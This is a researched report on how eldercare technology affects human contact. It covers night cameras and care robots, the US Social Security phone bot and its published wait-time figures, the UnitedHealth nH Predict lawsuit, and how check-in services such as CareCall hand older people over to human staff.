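Residents can lose contact with staff even if nobody loses a job. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they now visited residents' rooms less often. Whether this harms residents depends on how staff use the time saved. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) report in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that staff shifted effort towards "human touch" tasks. A resident is better off if his carer checks on him less while he sleeps and spends the time helping him eat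 at his own pace. But the surveys measured how staff divided their effort across a home, so they can't show whether the residents who lost visits were the ones who gained company.

### Cameras in place of night visits

In Sweden, municipalities run home care, and staff have traditionally driven from house to house at night to check on people. With a night camera, staff look at the person's bedroom on a screen at agreed times and go out only if something seems wrong. *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen* (Ellegård and Persson, 2026), a study covering nearly all Swedish municipalities, reports that about 20% of them offered night cameras in 2016 and about 80% in 2025. But only 382 home care recipients nationwide had one in 2016, and the number remains low in many municipalities. Socialstyrelsen's follow-up for 2026 reports that more people now have digital supervision.

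The main argument for the cameras was that they would save money. In 2018 the association that represents Swedish municipalities estimated savings of 1.4 billion kronor a year, mostly in driving time. Ellegård and Persson found no clear link between home-care costs from 2016 to 2023 and an index of how much each municipality relied on cameras, passive alarms, GPS alarms and daytime video calls. One reason may be that alarms, some of them false, send staff on extra trips. Another is that staff fill the time they save. A home-care manager quoted in the study said there are always things to do.

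In Socialstyrelsen's case study of the three municipalities, cameras and medicine dispensers took less staff time than visits, mainly because staff drove less. The municipalities mostly used the saved time to have the same staff handle more tasks, and in some cases to lighten their load or give existing clients more time. As far as the study shows, none of them cut staff as a result. But a woman who used to get a midnight visit doesn't benefit when her carer spends that time on a task for someone else.

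A client may not mind a camera replacing a midnight visit, since a check on someone asleep involves little company and may wake her. Some people in the case study slept better with a camera and found it less intrusive than a stranger in the bedroom, but others felt less safe. Bodens kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden, recommends the camera to residents who don't want to risk being woken or would rather not have visits. In two of the three municipalities, clients with cameras got fewer visits but were checked more often than before.

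The case study also warns that when staff visit less, people may become lonelier and staff may follow up their needs less well. A camera pointed at the bed or a sensor under the mattress misses things a visiting carer would notice, such as an untouched supper on the kitchen table.

Ellegård and Persson found that municipalities that used more of these technologies also recorded more falls that led to hospital treatment. This does not show that cameras cause falls. Sensors may help staff find people who have fallen and would otherwise have got up unaided and told no one, and doctors can more easily record a fall as the cause of an injury when someone knows what happened. People who feel safer may also take more risks. A person with a GPS alarm in Lund told a newspaper, in effect, that going out was less frightening because staff would come and lift them up if they fell. The alarm may be worthwhile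 for that person even if it adds to the number of falls.

### Devices that need people

Robots can also reduce the time staff spend with residents, even when no jobs are cut. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months in a Japanese care home that was trying out a lifting robot called Hug, the robot seal Paro and a humanoid robot called Pepper. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes the attempts to introduce them as failures. Fetterolf and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that lifting robots, which their makers promote as a way to free staff for other tasks, created more or different work instead. If the same number of staff must also fetch, clean and supervise a robot, they have less time for other work. Wright's research covers one home and three machines, all older than today's AI. It does not contradict the Japanese surveys, which describe averages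 across hundreds of homes and mostly concern simpler monitors.

For *What constitutes good care in the context of depopulating rural Korea*, Park, Jang and Hwang (2026) interviewed 16 village care managers in late 2023, during a trial of sensors and a shared data system in Jeongeup, a district that is losing population. The managers thought the devices could help keep people safe but could not replace visits. Some older residents rarely used their emergency alarms because they did not know how. One manager switched a resident's phone to flight mode for an interview, and the resident asked for help switching it back before the manager left. If the phone had stayed in flight mode, check-in calls would have failed until somebody visited.

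The managers had an interest in saying their work is irreplaceable, Park and colleagues did not count visits or hours, and the trial was in its first year. But none of the managers' examples depend on how good the technology is. Someone has to install a device, explain it, notice when it stops working and come back, and a budget that treats the device as a saving may leave out that person's hours.

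### One care plan, two outcomes

The same equipment can add to human contact or replace it. In an invented example, Ruth is 84 and lives alone. A carer visits her for half an hour on weekday mornings, and another looks in for ten minutes every night. Her daughter rings for ten minutes each evening, and Ruth plays cards with a neighbour for an hour on Thursdays. Her care agency then installs a night camera and an AI companion, which asks her every morning how she is and sends a report to the agency and to her daughter.

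| Each week | Before | Devices add to contact | Devices replace contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning visits | 5 × 30 min | 5 × 30 min | 3 × 30 min |
| Night checks in person | 7 × 10 min | none | none |
| Afternoon visits | none | 2 × 60 min | none |
| Daughter's calls | 7 × 10 min | 7 × 10 min | 4 × 10 min |
| Cards with the neighbour | 60 min | 60 min | none |
| Total time with people | 350 min | 400 min | 130 min |

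The plan that adds contact needs no extra staff time. Each night check took ten minutes plus 15 minutes of driving, or 175 minutes a week. Checking the camera takes two minutes a night, so the agency saves 161 minutes a week, enough for two hour-long afternoon visits with 15 minutes of driving each. Ruth loses seven short visits a week, most of which she slept through, and gains two long ones while she is awake.

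In the other plan, the agency drops two morning visits because the companion asks the same questions, and it uses the time saved on night checks for other clients. Ruth's daughter reads the reports and calls less often. Ruth enjoys talking with the companion and stops going out to play cards. Each change looks small to the person who makes it, but together they cut Ruth's time with people by almost two-thirds. The agency's records would show only the lost visits.

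### Whether something is better than nothing

Defenders of AI companions and check-in calls can reply that many people have no visits to displace, so refusing them a device because a person would be better does not help them. In the villages around Jeongeup, houses stand far apart, and in some villages almost everyone lives alone. One care manager told Park and colleagues that when nobody has seen a person for a couple of days, someone should check whether they have died. Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. New York's ElliQ programme has a waiting list, and the people on it cannot all have a daily visitor instead.

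This reply holds for a man on a waiting list for home care who gets a check-in call in the meantime, but not for Ruth's two lost mornings, because without the companion she would have had a carer. Whether it holds depends entirely on what would happen to the particular person over the next few months without the device, which can't be determined from national staff shortages.

An agency might say it would have lost Ruth's morning visits anyway, because a carer resigned and nobody applied for the job. That may well be true, and if so, the companion is better than nothing. Her family or her council can check by asking whether the agency advertised the job, at what wage, and whether the visits came back when it hired someone. The wage matters because a shortage of carers depends partly on the pay offered. In Japan in 2017, care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum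 wage was 902 yen.

The reply can also stop being true of the man on the waiting list. If the council counts him as served once he gets a stopgap check-in call, he may lose his place in the queue and never get a visit. A neighbour who used to knock now and then might stop, assuming that the service is looking after him. The council could prevent the first problem by recording that the call does not change his place on the list.

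It is harder to judge a council that replaces night checks with cameras and gives the time it saves to people on the waiting list. The cameras displace visits that some people slept through, and others get care for the first time. On balance this could be the right decision, but the council should first ask the people who would lose their visits, and some of them will have good reasons to refuse.

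### Rules that protect human contact

Contracts and funding rules can make it harder for a device to replace a person unnoticed. The simplest rule is to leave device time out of the count of care. Before the devices, Ruth's agency made 12 contacts with her a week, five visits and seven night checks. In the plan that replaces contact, it makes 17, made up of three visits, seven camera checks and seven check-ins through the companion. A funder that counts contacts would record an increase of more than 40%, even though the time staff spend in her home has fallen from 220 minutes to 90.

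How an agency is paid also affects its incentive to replace visits with devices. An agency paid a fixed sum per client keeps the money when it drops a visit, while one that bills by the hour loses income unless it can bill for the device. The hourly agency will therefore press the funder to count the device's time. The funder can instead pay for devices on a separate budget line, at a price that covers the staff who install and maintain them.

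A minimum of human contact would go further by setting how many visits a person must get each week and how long each must last, regardless of any device. But a minimum can become the standard amount. If the minimum is three visits, an agency whose clients get five is allowed to cut two. A rule based on each person's existing plan would avoid this, for example by banning any cut in visits for six months after a device arrives unless someone reassesses the person face to face. The person should be able to waive the rule, since some people want fewer visits, but the agency should not be able to waive it for them.

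Japanese law requires nursing homes to have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and sensors don't count toward that minimum. In practice, the rule gives weak protection. Eggleston and colleagues found an average of 1.2 residents for each care worker or nurse in long-stay homes. Although that figure counts part-timers the same as full-timers, it suggests that a typical home could lose many staff before it broke the rule. The rule also doesn't set how much time each resident gets, and a government short of care workers may be tempted to lower the minimum for homes that install monitors.

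Some Swedish municipalities let people choose instead. Lerums kommun, near Gothenburg, lets residents decide whether staff do their night checks in person or by camera. Someone with two checks a night can have one of each, and the municipality records the choice in a consent form and in the person's care plan. Socialstyrelsen favours offering this choice. It judges that cameras and medicine dispensers have more potential than visits alone to improve care if people can choose between the devices and visits. It also judges that a municipality that offers only the technology becomes less able to meet people's needs. It recommends that municipalities actively offer social activities to people who have the devices.

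Choice protects people less well if they have dementia, or if they agree to whatever the municipality suggests because they are afraid of seeming difficult. The choice can also disappear over time. If 15 of the 20 people on a night round switch to cameras, the round still needs a car and a driver, and each of the five remaining visits costs much more. A manager under pressure to save money will then have a strong argument for ending the round, which would leave the five people with cameras whether they want them or not. To keep the choice open, the municipality has to commit in advance to funding a round that will look wasteful.

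National rules may follow. In October 2023 the Swedish government appointed an inquiry, Utredningen om digital teknik i socialtjänsten, to propose regulation of such technology in social services. Its report is *Digital teknik på lika villkor* (2025). Inspectors can enforce any such rules only if someone recorded how much human contact each person had before the device arrived. For Ruth, that record would include her daughter's calls and her Thursday card game as well as the agency's visits.

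## How benefit and insurance services keep or block the route to a person

Older people who want to contest a cut in their care or find out why their pension has stopped usually start with a phone call. Automated systems now answer many of those calls, and some insurers also use software to help judge how long a patient needs care. Benefit agencies and insurers still employ people who can correct mistakes, but many people who need their help never reach them. The best-documented phone line is the US Social Security Administration's. Its staff have answered many more calls since 2025, but the waiting time the agency publishes leaves out most of the time callers wait. At insurers, patients reach a person by filing an appeal, but few patients file one.

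### A call through an automated line

Suppose an 82-year-old widow rings a pensions office to ask whether she can claim on her late husband's record. A synthetic voice asks how it can help, and she explains about the funeral, the bank and a letter she can't find. Software converts her speech into text and matches it to the closest topic on a list. The line then plays the stored answer for that topic and asks whether she needs anything else. If she repeats her question, she will probably hear the same answer. This continues until she says the word that brings a member of staff, the system stops trying and transfers her, or either hangs up.

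Small error rates at each step add up. If the software transcribes 95 calls in 100 correctly, picks the right topic for 90% of those, and has a stored answer that fits 85% of the remainder, only about 73 callers in 100 get a useful answer. The widow's chances are lower because she asks her question as part of a story, and the answer depends on facts about her that no stored answer includes.

The bot on Social Security's national phone line has answers to 74 common questions, according to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's Office of the Inspector General. AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls. When the caller asked how to estimate a benefit, the bot recommended the agency's website, and when asked again, it explained how to apply online. Both times it told the caller to "feel free to hang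 up". On other calls it could not answer basic questions about spousal and survivor benefits, or it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate program for people with little money. A widow who believed a wrong answer might never claim her benefits.

Callers who know to say "agent" can try that to get past the bot. John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called about his son's benefits with a question too specific for the stored answers. He told KFF Health News, in *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, that pressing keys did nothing and that he reached a person only when the bot "glitched or whatever".

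Kristen Dama, a lawyer at a legal-aid organisation in Philadelphia, told AARP that many of her clients have mental health or cognitive problems and need a trained person to help them get to the point. People in the Oxford-led chatbot experiment had similar trouble knowing which symptoms to mention. Dama also said the bot had improved dramatically since its launch. A current language model could ask the widow a few questions before answering, but to do what a clerk does, it would still need access to her record and permission to act on it.

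### Why managers like calls that never reach staff

In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), about 4,500 people answered 33 million calls to the national line, or roughly 600 a month each. Between May and September, automation handled about two million calls a month. At 600 calls per person, the agency would have needed some 3,300 more staff to take them. The true number would be lower because simple calls are shorter, but with a gap that large, a manager short of money would want automation to handle as many calls as possible.

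Callers also benefit when the automated system handles their request. They can order a replacement Medicare card at midnight, while staff work only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays.

But the number of calls that end without reaching staff also includes callers who gave up. The agency counts people as abandoning the automated system only if they hang up before giving a response or completing a task. A caller who asks a question, gets an answer about something else and hangs up seems to count as served. One of Dama's clients called to find out whether the agency had processed an appeal over a disability overpayment, and the bot talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. If the client had then hung up, the agency would probably have counted the call as served.

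The agency has little other data to correct the count. It surveys people who have spoken to staff, and 87% of respondents said the first contact settled their problem. People who dealt only with the automated system don't get that survey, though they can leave comments on the website. A simple check would be to measure how many of them call again within a week, since a caller whose question the system answered has less reason to call back.

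Managers also choose which numbers to publish. Frank Bisignano, who became commissioner in 2025, told Congress that he had redesigned the agency's performance page to stress automated calls and play down waiting times, which he called "discouraging" and thought might put people off calling. Even if he is right, a person deciding whether to phone or travel to an office needs to know how long the call will take.

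### The bot arrives as staff leave

Social Security pays about 75 million people. Under President Biden, the agency tested a phone bot but held it back. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, told KFF Health News that her team wanted to clean up the policy data behind its answers first. The Trump administration put a bot on the national line in April 2025, and in July the agency said the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls.

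The agency was also shrinking. It lost about 7,500 employees, or 13%, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026), an analysis for the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Fewer than 100 people joined the agency in 2025. The number of staff available for the national line also fell 13%, from 4,672 in October 2024 to 4,052 in June 2025. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office employees a day to answer national calls.

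Dolores Taylor, who is 84 and lives in a remote town on the Alaskan coast, had closed her old bank account, and her payments had stopped. She told AARP that she repeatedly rang her local office and the national line without reaching anyone, and that a callback she requested never came. The agency's website rejected her middle initial and locked her out. The nearest office she could have gone to was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's staff eventually resolved the problem. AARP doesn't say that the bot stopped her. The phone, the callback and the website all failed, and someone with only one of them would have run out of options sooner.

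Inquisitr's *Social Security Wait Times Have Doubled* (2026) reports on an American disability-rights group's interviews with 52 attorneys and disability specialists. The interviewees complained that Social Security's phone system often misinterprets even people who speak clearly. An agency spokesman called the research "biased". People who contact advocates have usually had trouble already, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is. The agency's satisfaction survey can't show this either, because it leaves out those callers.

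### How a 13-minute and a 64-minute wait can both be true

The Social Security Administration reported an average speed of answer of 13.3 minutes for June 2025. Callers who stayed on hold until someone answered waited an average of 64.5 minutes that month, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose staff had waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes on test calls, accused the commissioner of lying. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the agency pointed out that the auditors had found its published figures accurate.

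The SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated the figures and found them correct, but they measure something narrower than most people would assume. When the expected wait for staff is more than five minutes, the line offers to call back, and if the caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero. In fiscal year 2025 it made 23.8 million such callbacks, which came after an average of 109 minutes, and staff answered another 9.3 million callers who had stayed on hold. The average excludes calls that the bot handled, because those callers never joined the queue for staff.

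If 21 of every 100 callers in June hold for 64.5 minutes each and the other 79 take a callback and count as zero, the average wait is about 13.5 minutes, almost exactly the published figure. The split of 21 and 79 is inferred from the two averages, but the same method comes close for the whole year, where the numbers of callers are known. Callers who held waited 59 minutes on average and made up 28% of those whom staff served, which gives an average of 16.6 minutes, compared with the agency's figure of between 15 and 16.

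The same method gives the average wait with callbacks included.

| 2025 | Published speed of answer | Average wait on hold | Average wait for a callback | Estimated share who held | Average wait, callbacks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30 min | 100 min | 152 min | 30% | 137 min |
| September | 7 min | 19 min | 62 min | 37% | 46 min |

The New Republic, citing the Washington Post, reported that an earlier draft of the audit put the total wait at between 46 minutes and more than two hours, and that the passage was deleted shortly before publication. The estimates in the table use only numbers from the published audit and match the draft's.

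The published average fell by about three-quarters between January and September, and the wait with callbacks included fell by two-thirds. Callers therefore reached staff much sooner, though the wait was always far longer than seven minutes. The measure can also easily improve without anyone reaching staff sooner. If 90 of June's 100 callers had taken a callback, the average speed of answer would have dropped to 6.5 minutes even with everyone waiting just as long to speak to staff.

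A callback is usually better than holding because the caller can do other things while she waits, but the agency doesn't tell her when to expect it, and she has to stay near the phone and hear it ring. The system tries three times. If staff haven't reached her by closing time, it cancels the request, and she has to start again the next day. Before the auditors published their report, the agency could not say how often callbacks came within the estimated time, because it had never recorded its estimates.

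These averages exclude people who failed to get through. About 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 ended because the caller gave up in the queue, missed the callbacks, never got one, or heard a message that all lines were busy. Staff handled 33 million, so roughly 57% of attempts to reach a person succeeded. These figures count calls, so one person, such as Dolores Taylor, may account for several of the failures.

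### How far the line had improved by late 2026

The agency reports much faster phone service since then. Its average speed of answer was 0.6 minutes in July 2026, according to the Social Security Administration (2026), and 5.6 minutes for the fiscal year that ended in September, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. In the last six months of fiscal year 2026, nobody got a busy message, and automation, including call routing, handled 40% of calls, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

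Foster reports in *Social Security had about 25 million abandoned calls*, an account of the inspector general's November 2026 review, that the agency still counts callbacks as zero wait time. The line offers callbacks only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes, so the 0.6 minutes could mean either that almost nobody waits or that nearly everyone facing a longer wait takes a callback. The average time to a callback would show which is true. The agency already tracks this figure but no longer regularly publishes it.

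The number of calls that staff answered is better evidence. The Social Security Administration's *COSS Letter to Senator Collins* compares October to April in three successive years. The national line received 48.2 million calls in the first period, ending in April 2024, and 48.3 million in the last, ending in April 2026. Staff answered 16.3 million calls in the first period and 22.9 million in the last, an increase of 40%. That is a large improvement for callers to the national line, and the bot can't have produced it alone, because people answered these calls.

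Part of that gain came at the expense of local offices, whose staff answered 11.8 million calls in the later period, down from 14.7 million. Across the national and local lines combined, staff still answered about 12% more calls. The agency told its inspector general that it moved nearly 2,600 employees to support the national line in fiscal year 2026, but the inspector general's auditors have not examined how this affected work at the offices. People who used to call their local office to avoid an automated system may now reach one there too, since automation was handling about 37% of calls to local offices by May 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Commissioner Visits Ohio to Highlight Agency's Customer Service Transformation* (2026).

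The agency's often-quoted claim that it served 65% more callers in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before is probably overstated. Until April 2025, it counted each response from its automated system as a call, so a person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's address was counted twice. After the correction, automation handled about two million calls a month. At that rate all year, the total served would be about 57 million instead of 68 million, or about 39% more than the year before. The true increase may lie between 39% and 65%, since more people called in early 2025, when a new law changed the benefits of more than three million people.

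A caller who gets through in a minute can still learn that nobody has looked at her case. IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026) reports that first-time disability claims awaiting a decision rose from 853,000 in a June 2026 update to 911,000 at the end of September, and that the number of people waiting for an appeal hearing rose from about 281,000 to 358,000 over twelve months. Backlogs have several causes, and first decisions did come faster than a year earlier. Critics told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), that temporary staff transfers were only moving the bottleneck, a criticism Bisignano dismissed.

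### Appeals against an insurer's forecast

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. He had Medicare Advantage, a version of the federal health insurance for older people in which a private company runs the plan. His insurer, UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate leads a lawsuit, filed in November 2023, over nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with records of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

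The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the forecasts in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage. Internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and staff who missed it risked discipline, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is about five hours. The target presumably applied to averages over many patients, but even then staff who let one patient stay longer would need to shorten someone else's stay.

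In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything and describes it as a tool that helps patients and care teams plan. Care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. When they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to a doctor, who reviews it individually. NaviHealth has about 2,000 of these coordinators and 122 doctors.

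Both accounts could be largely true. A doctor may sign every denial while the forecast influences which patients the coordinators refer, and when. If the doctor also sees the forecast, experiments on automation bias suggest it will pull her judgement towards the predicted date. How often the doctors disagreed with the forecast, and whether they judged the case before seeing it, therefore matter more than who signed. A US Medicare rule bars insurers from deciding by algorithm alone, but it does little to resolve a dispute in which the company says a doctor always decides.

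A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is consistent with the plaintiffs' case, but naviHealth took over reviewing the claims when UnitedHealth introduced the program, so stricter reviewers could also explain the increase.

In February 2025 a federal judge found that Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims under state law, as The Minnesota Star Tribune reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two contract claims survived, so the court can judge whether UnitedHealth kept to its insurance documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*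 (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how the program works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and what incentives the coordinators had, but lets it withhold the source code and data. By August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over damages and a late defence, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), and the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

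Patients meanwhile have to rely on appeals. The lawsuit's most quoted figure, a 90% error rate, is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a reviewer reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals per 1,000 denials, too few to show much about whether the other 998 were wrong. People probably appeal when their case is strong, and some denials may be reversed only because new paperwork arrives.

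Across all Medicare Advantage plans, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials, or roughly 384,000, and insurers overturned more than 80% of those, or at least 307,000. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million. If only 11% of these unchallenged denials were also wrong, patients lost care they were entitled to about as often as they won it back on appeal.

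In an insurer's records, a denial that no one appeals looks settled, and so does a call that ends with the bot, whether the person was satisfied or too ill to go on. A patient who has to appeal may be in a nursing home with a broken leg, and often depends on a daughter with time to find the papers.

Insurers could learn how many unchallenged denials are wrong if a regulator drew 400 of them at random each year and had independent doctors review the files without seeing the forecast. A sample of that size would estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points, and any patient whose denial was wrong could get the care or the money back. If the rate were high, the regulator could require a second doctor's review before coverage ends, even if the patient doesn't ask for one.

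### What a right to a person has to include

Spain's customer-service law and the EU's directive on financial contracts made at a distance (2023/2673) now include a right to reach a person, and American politicians have proposed similar rights. Social Security callers could already say "agent" and join the queue, which is close to such a right, but about 25 million calls still failed in fiscal year 2025. How much a right to reach a person helps therefore depends heavily on its terms.

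A time limit should run from when a caller asks for a person until she is talking to one, including any wait for a callback. Under Social Security's present method, an agency could meet a ten-minute limit by calling everyone back two hours later. Callers whom staff haven't called back by closing time should be first in the queue the next morning. The phone line should tell callers at the start how to reach a person, and it should not hang up until they say they have finished.

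Someone other than the agency should test the line. AARP's 25 calls exposed wrong answers but were too few to show how often they occur. A regulator could pay older volunteers, including some with hearing loss or mild memory problems, to make 400 calls a month with set questions. They would record whether they reached a person, how long it took, and whether the answer was right. The monthly results would be accurate to within about five percentage points and would include callers who gave up.

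A strict time limit would also cost money, because the agency would need staff to answer the calls. An agency with a fixed budget would be tempted to move more staff from its local offices to the phones, as Social Security has done, and people at the offices would wait longer. A rule that covers only the phone line would not catch those delays, so the agency should also have to report waits for office appointments and decisions.

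The person who answers also needs the authority to fix the problem. In May 2025, Social Security stopped paying a woman in the Houston area after her bank changed its routing number, the code that directs payments to it. The agency had flagged her account for possible fraud, and she had to borrow from her family. Her financial adviser told KFF Health News that she then had to travel 30 minutes to the nearest office to prove who she was. The same rule would have required Dolores Taylor to take the flight or the ferry, even if someone had answered her call quickly.

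## How a companion, monitor or check-in call passes a person to human help

Unlike someone who calls a benefits office, an older woman who has fallen or stopped eating may not ask anyone for help, so a device in her home is useful in an emergency only if it brings a person to her. In a handoff, an AI system passes a person, with the relevant information, to a human who can act. The best-documented example in eldercare is CLOVA CareCall, the South Korean check-in service. It has led social workers to people who were seriously ill, but it has also sent requests to staff who had no power to meet them. How well handoffs work depends heavily on how many hours staff have to follow up, and researchers have tested few of the practices meant to improve handoffs.

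In late 2024 Chung Yun-hee, who was in her seventies and lived alone near Seoul, was vomiting in her bathroom when she got a call from CareCall, software known to its users as Talking Buddy. She managed a few words and hung up. The software alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026).

### From a trigger to a knock on the door

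Chung's handoff could have broken down at any of seven steps.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Words, silence, a missed routine or a request sets off the handoff | She says "fine", or the television drowns her out |
| Decision | Software or a person judges whether she needs a human | A crisis sounds like a routine complaint |
| Message | Staff learn who she is, what happened and where | The alert gives a code without the reason |
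| Named recipient | One particular person is responsible for the alert | It lands in a shared inbox, and everyone leaves it to someone else |
| Acknowledgement | The recipient confirms that she has it | An unread alert looks the same as one that staff have dealt with |
| Action | She rings, visits or sends someone | She has no key, no car or no authority |
| Escalation | If nobody confirms in time, the alert goes to someone else | Everyone on the list is asleep |

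How soon help can come depends largely on the trigger. CareCall happened to ring while Chung was ill. If it calls a woman at ten every Monday and Thursday, and she falls at a random time, she will wait 43 hours on average for the next call, and up to four days. Calls this far apart can show that she is eating less than last month, but they are a poor way to detect an emergency.

Human help can take even longer to arrive when a person stops answering. Jang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, gave 100 people in the Korean county of Pyeongchang a smart speaker that asked every day how they were. If someone stopped answering, the software by default waited three days before flagging the case, and staff reviewed flags on working days. If a man answered on Tuesday evening and had a stroke an hour later, the flag would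 appear on Friday evening and staff would see it on Monday morning, more than five days after the stroke.

A missed routine alerts staff sooner if the routine is daily. *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, a small randomised feasibility trial, gave people a device with an "OK" button to press at an agreed time each day. If they didn't press it, staff rang them, then rang a contact they had named, and called the emergency services if they could reach neither and believed the person was at serious risk. Someone who collapsed just after pressing the button would wait about a day for that first call. Forgotten presses also add work for staff, who would make an average of ten extra calls a day if 200 people each forgot one day in 20.

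A direct request is the fastest trigger for human help. In Pyeongchang, saying "Help me" to the speaker connected people to a control centre staffed around the clock. Jeju Special Self-Governing Province (2024) connects its speakers to 119, the Korean emergency number, when someone says a similar phrase. The Pyeongchang speakers made three such calls in six months, all from misheard commands. At that rate, 10,000 speakers would make about 600 false emergency calls a year. A control centre that checks calls first keeps false alarms from reaching ambulance dispatchers, but it adds a step in a real emergency. No real emergency arose in Pyeongchang, so the study did not test whether the speaker would recognise the weak voice of someone lying on the bathroom floor.

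Voice triggers also leave people out. Jang and colleagues excluded 187 of the 556 people they considered because of poor hearing or cognitive impairment. Many of those people would need a handoff more than the participants did, and it would have to work without speech, for example through a sensor or a visit.

The last person an alert can reach has to be someone on paid duty at that hour, because the other contacts may all be unavailable at once. Suppose an alert goes to a daughter, then after ten minutes to a neighbour, and ten minutes later to a care worker, and each can respond 70% of the time. If their absences were unrelated, fewer than three alerts in 100 would go unanswered. But at three in the morning, all three are probably asleep.

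### What happens after CareCall rings

Staff at a public institution register a person on a website, and the CareCall chatbot then phones that person, usually once or twice a week. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the process. The chatbot asks about meals, sleep, health, exercise and going out, and refers back to earlier calls. An average call lasts about 90 seconds. The software codes each answer as yes or no and sends staff a report. If the person doesn't pick up, it tries up to three times and then reports the call as "not received".

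In March 2025, Naver Care Call had about 30,000 users at 140 institutions. A year later it had about 50,000 users at about 150 institutions, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI가 안부 묻자 달라졌다"…네이버 케어콜, 사회적 가치 340억원 창출* (2026).

Some answers raise an alert. When someone with a broken rib mentioned discomfort, the social worker's screen showed "pain around the chest" in red. Staff who see such an alert read the transcript, listen to the recording, call the person and, if necessary, ask local officials to step in. One woman with mild dementia had wandered off and got lost when her scheduled call came. She answered, and officials were able to find her.

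The software also flags remarks that are not emergencies. In The Star's report, reprinted from The New York Times, a supervisor in Gyeonggi province said that "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" is often a figure of speech among older people, and that staff who ring back frequently find the person cheerful. These calls take time, but missing a real crisis is worse, and no study described here, including Kang and colleagues', measured how often CareCall misses one.

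*Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the people involved. It draws on observations of and interviews with 34 users, monitoring staff and developers, mainly around a 2022 pilot of CareCall in Seoul. Jo was an intern at NAVER, which makes CareCall. The users were in their fifties and sixties, younger than most people in eldercare, and nearly all had low incomes. Many had illnesses that made them afraid of collapsing alone, and they wanted CareCall to detect an emergency and call an ambulance. One person had signed up for check-up calls from a welfare centre, a health centre and a church because they feared dying alone.

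The developers had decided against sending emergency help because they did not trust the detection enough to promise it. NAVER nevertheless says the service can detect signs of crisis and "immediately connects the caller" to welfare agencies or medical institutions. Both can be true if the connection is an alert on a social worker's screen, but someone who lives alone could reasonably take NAVER's description to mean that an ambulance will come.

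Users also asked the chatbot for meals, for someone to go with them to the doctor, and for help with medical bills. One user kept saying that they were ill and short of money, and asked to talk to a person who could help. The chatbot could not connect them to anyone and could only suggest seeing a doctor.

The Seoul staff who monitored the calls were part-time workers outside the social services department, and they could only sympathise and pass requests on to the municipality. In some other places, welfare officers monitored the calls and could enrol a person in a meal programme as soon as they learned of the need. The chatbot was the same everywhere, so what happened to a request depended on who received it.

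### The hours behind the alerts

The 140 institutions had 30,000 users, an average of about 214 each. If CareCall called 200 users twice a week, it would make 400 calls. If it flagged 5% of those calls and each follow-up took 30 minutes, staff would need ten hours a week for follow-ups.

Unanswered calls add to this. In Pyeongchang's worst round, about 8% of the automated calls failed. At that rate, the 400 calls would leave staff with 32 people to ring, which takes more than five hours at ten minutes each. If four of them still don't answer and each visit takes an hour, that brings the total to about 19 hours, or half a full-time job.

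How long people wait for help depends on when the calls are made as well as on the total number of flags. If CareCall rings everyone on Monday and Thursday mornings, ten flags arrive together, and a single worker reaches the last person four and a half hours after the first. If it spreads the calls over five weekdays, four flags arrive each day and the last person waits an hour and a half. Putting people with chest pain at the top of the list also helps, if the software recognises the symptom.

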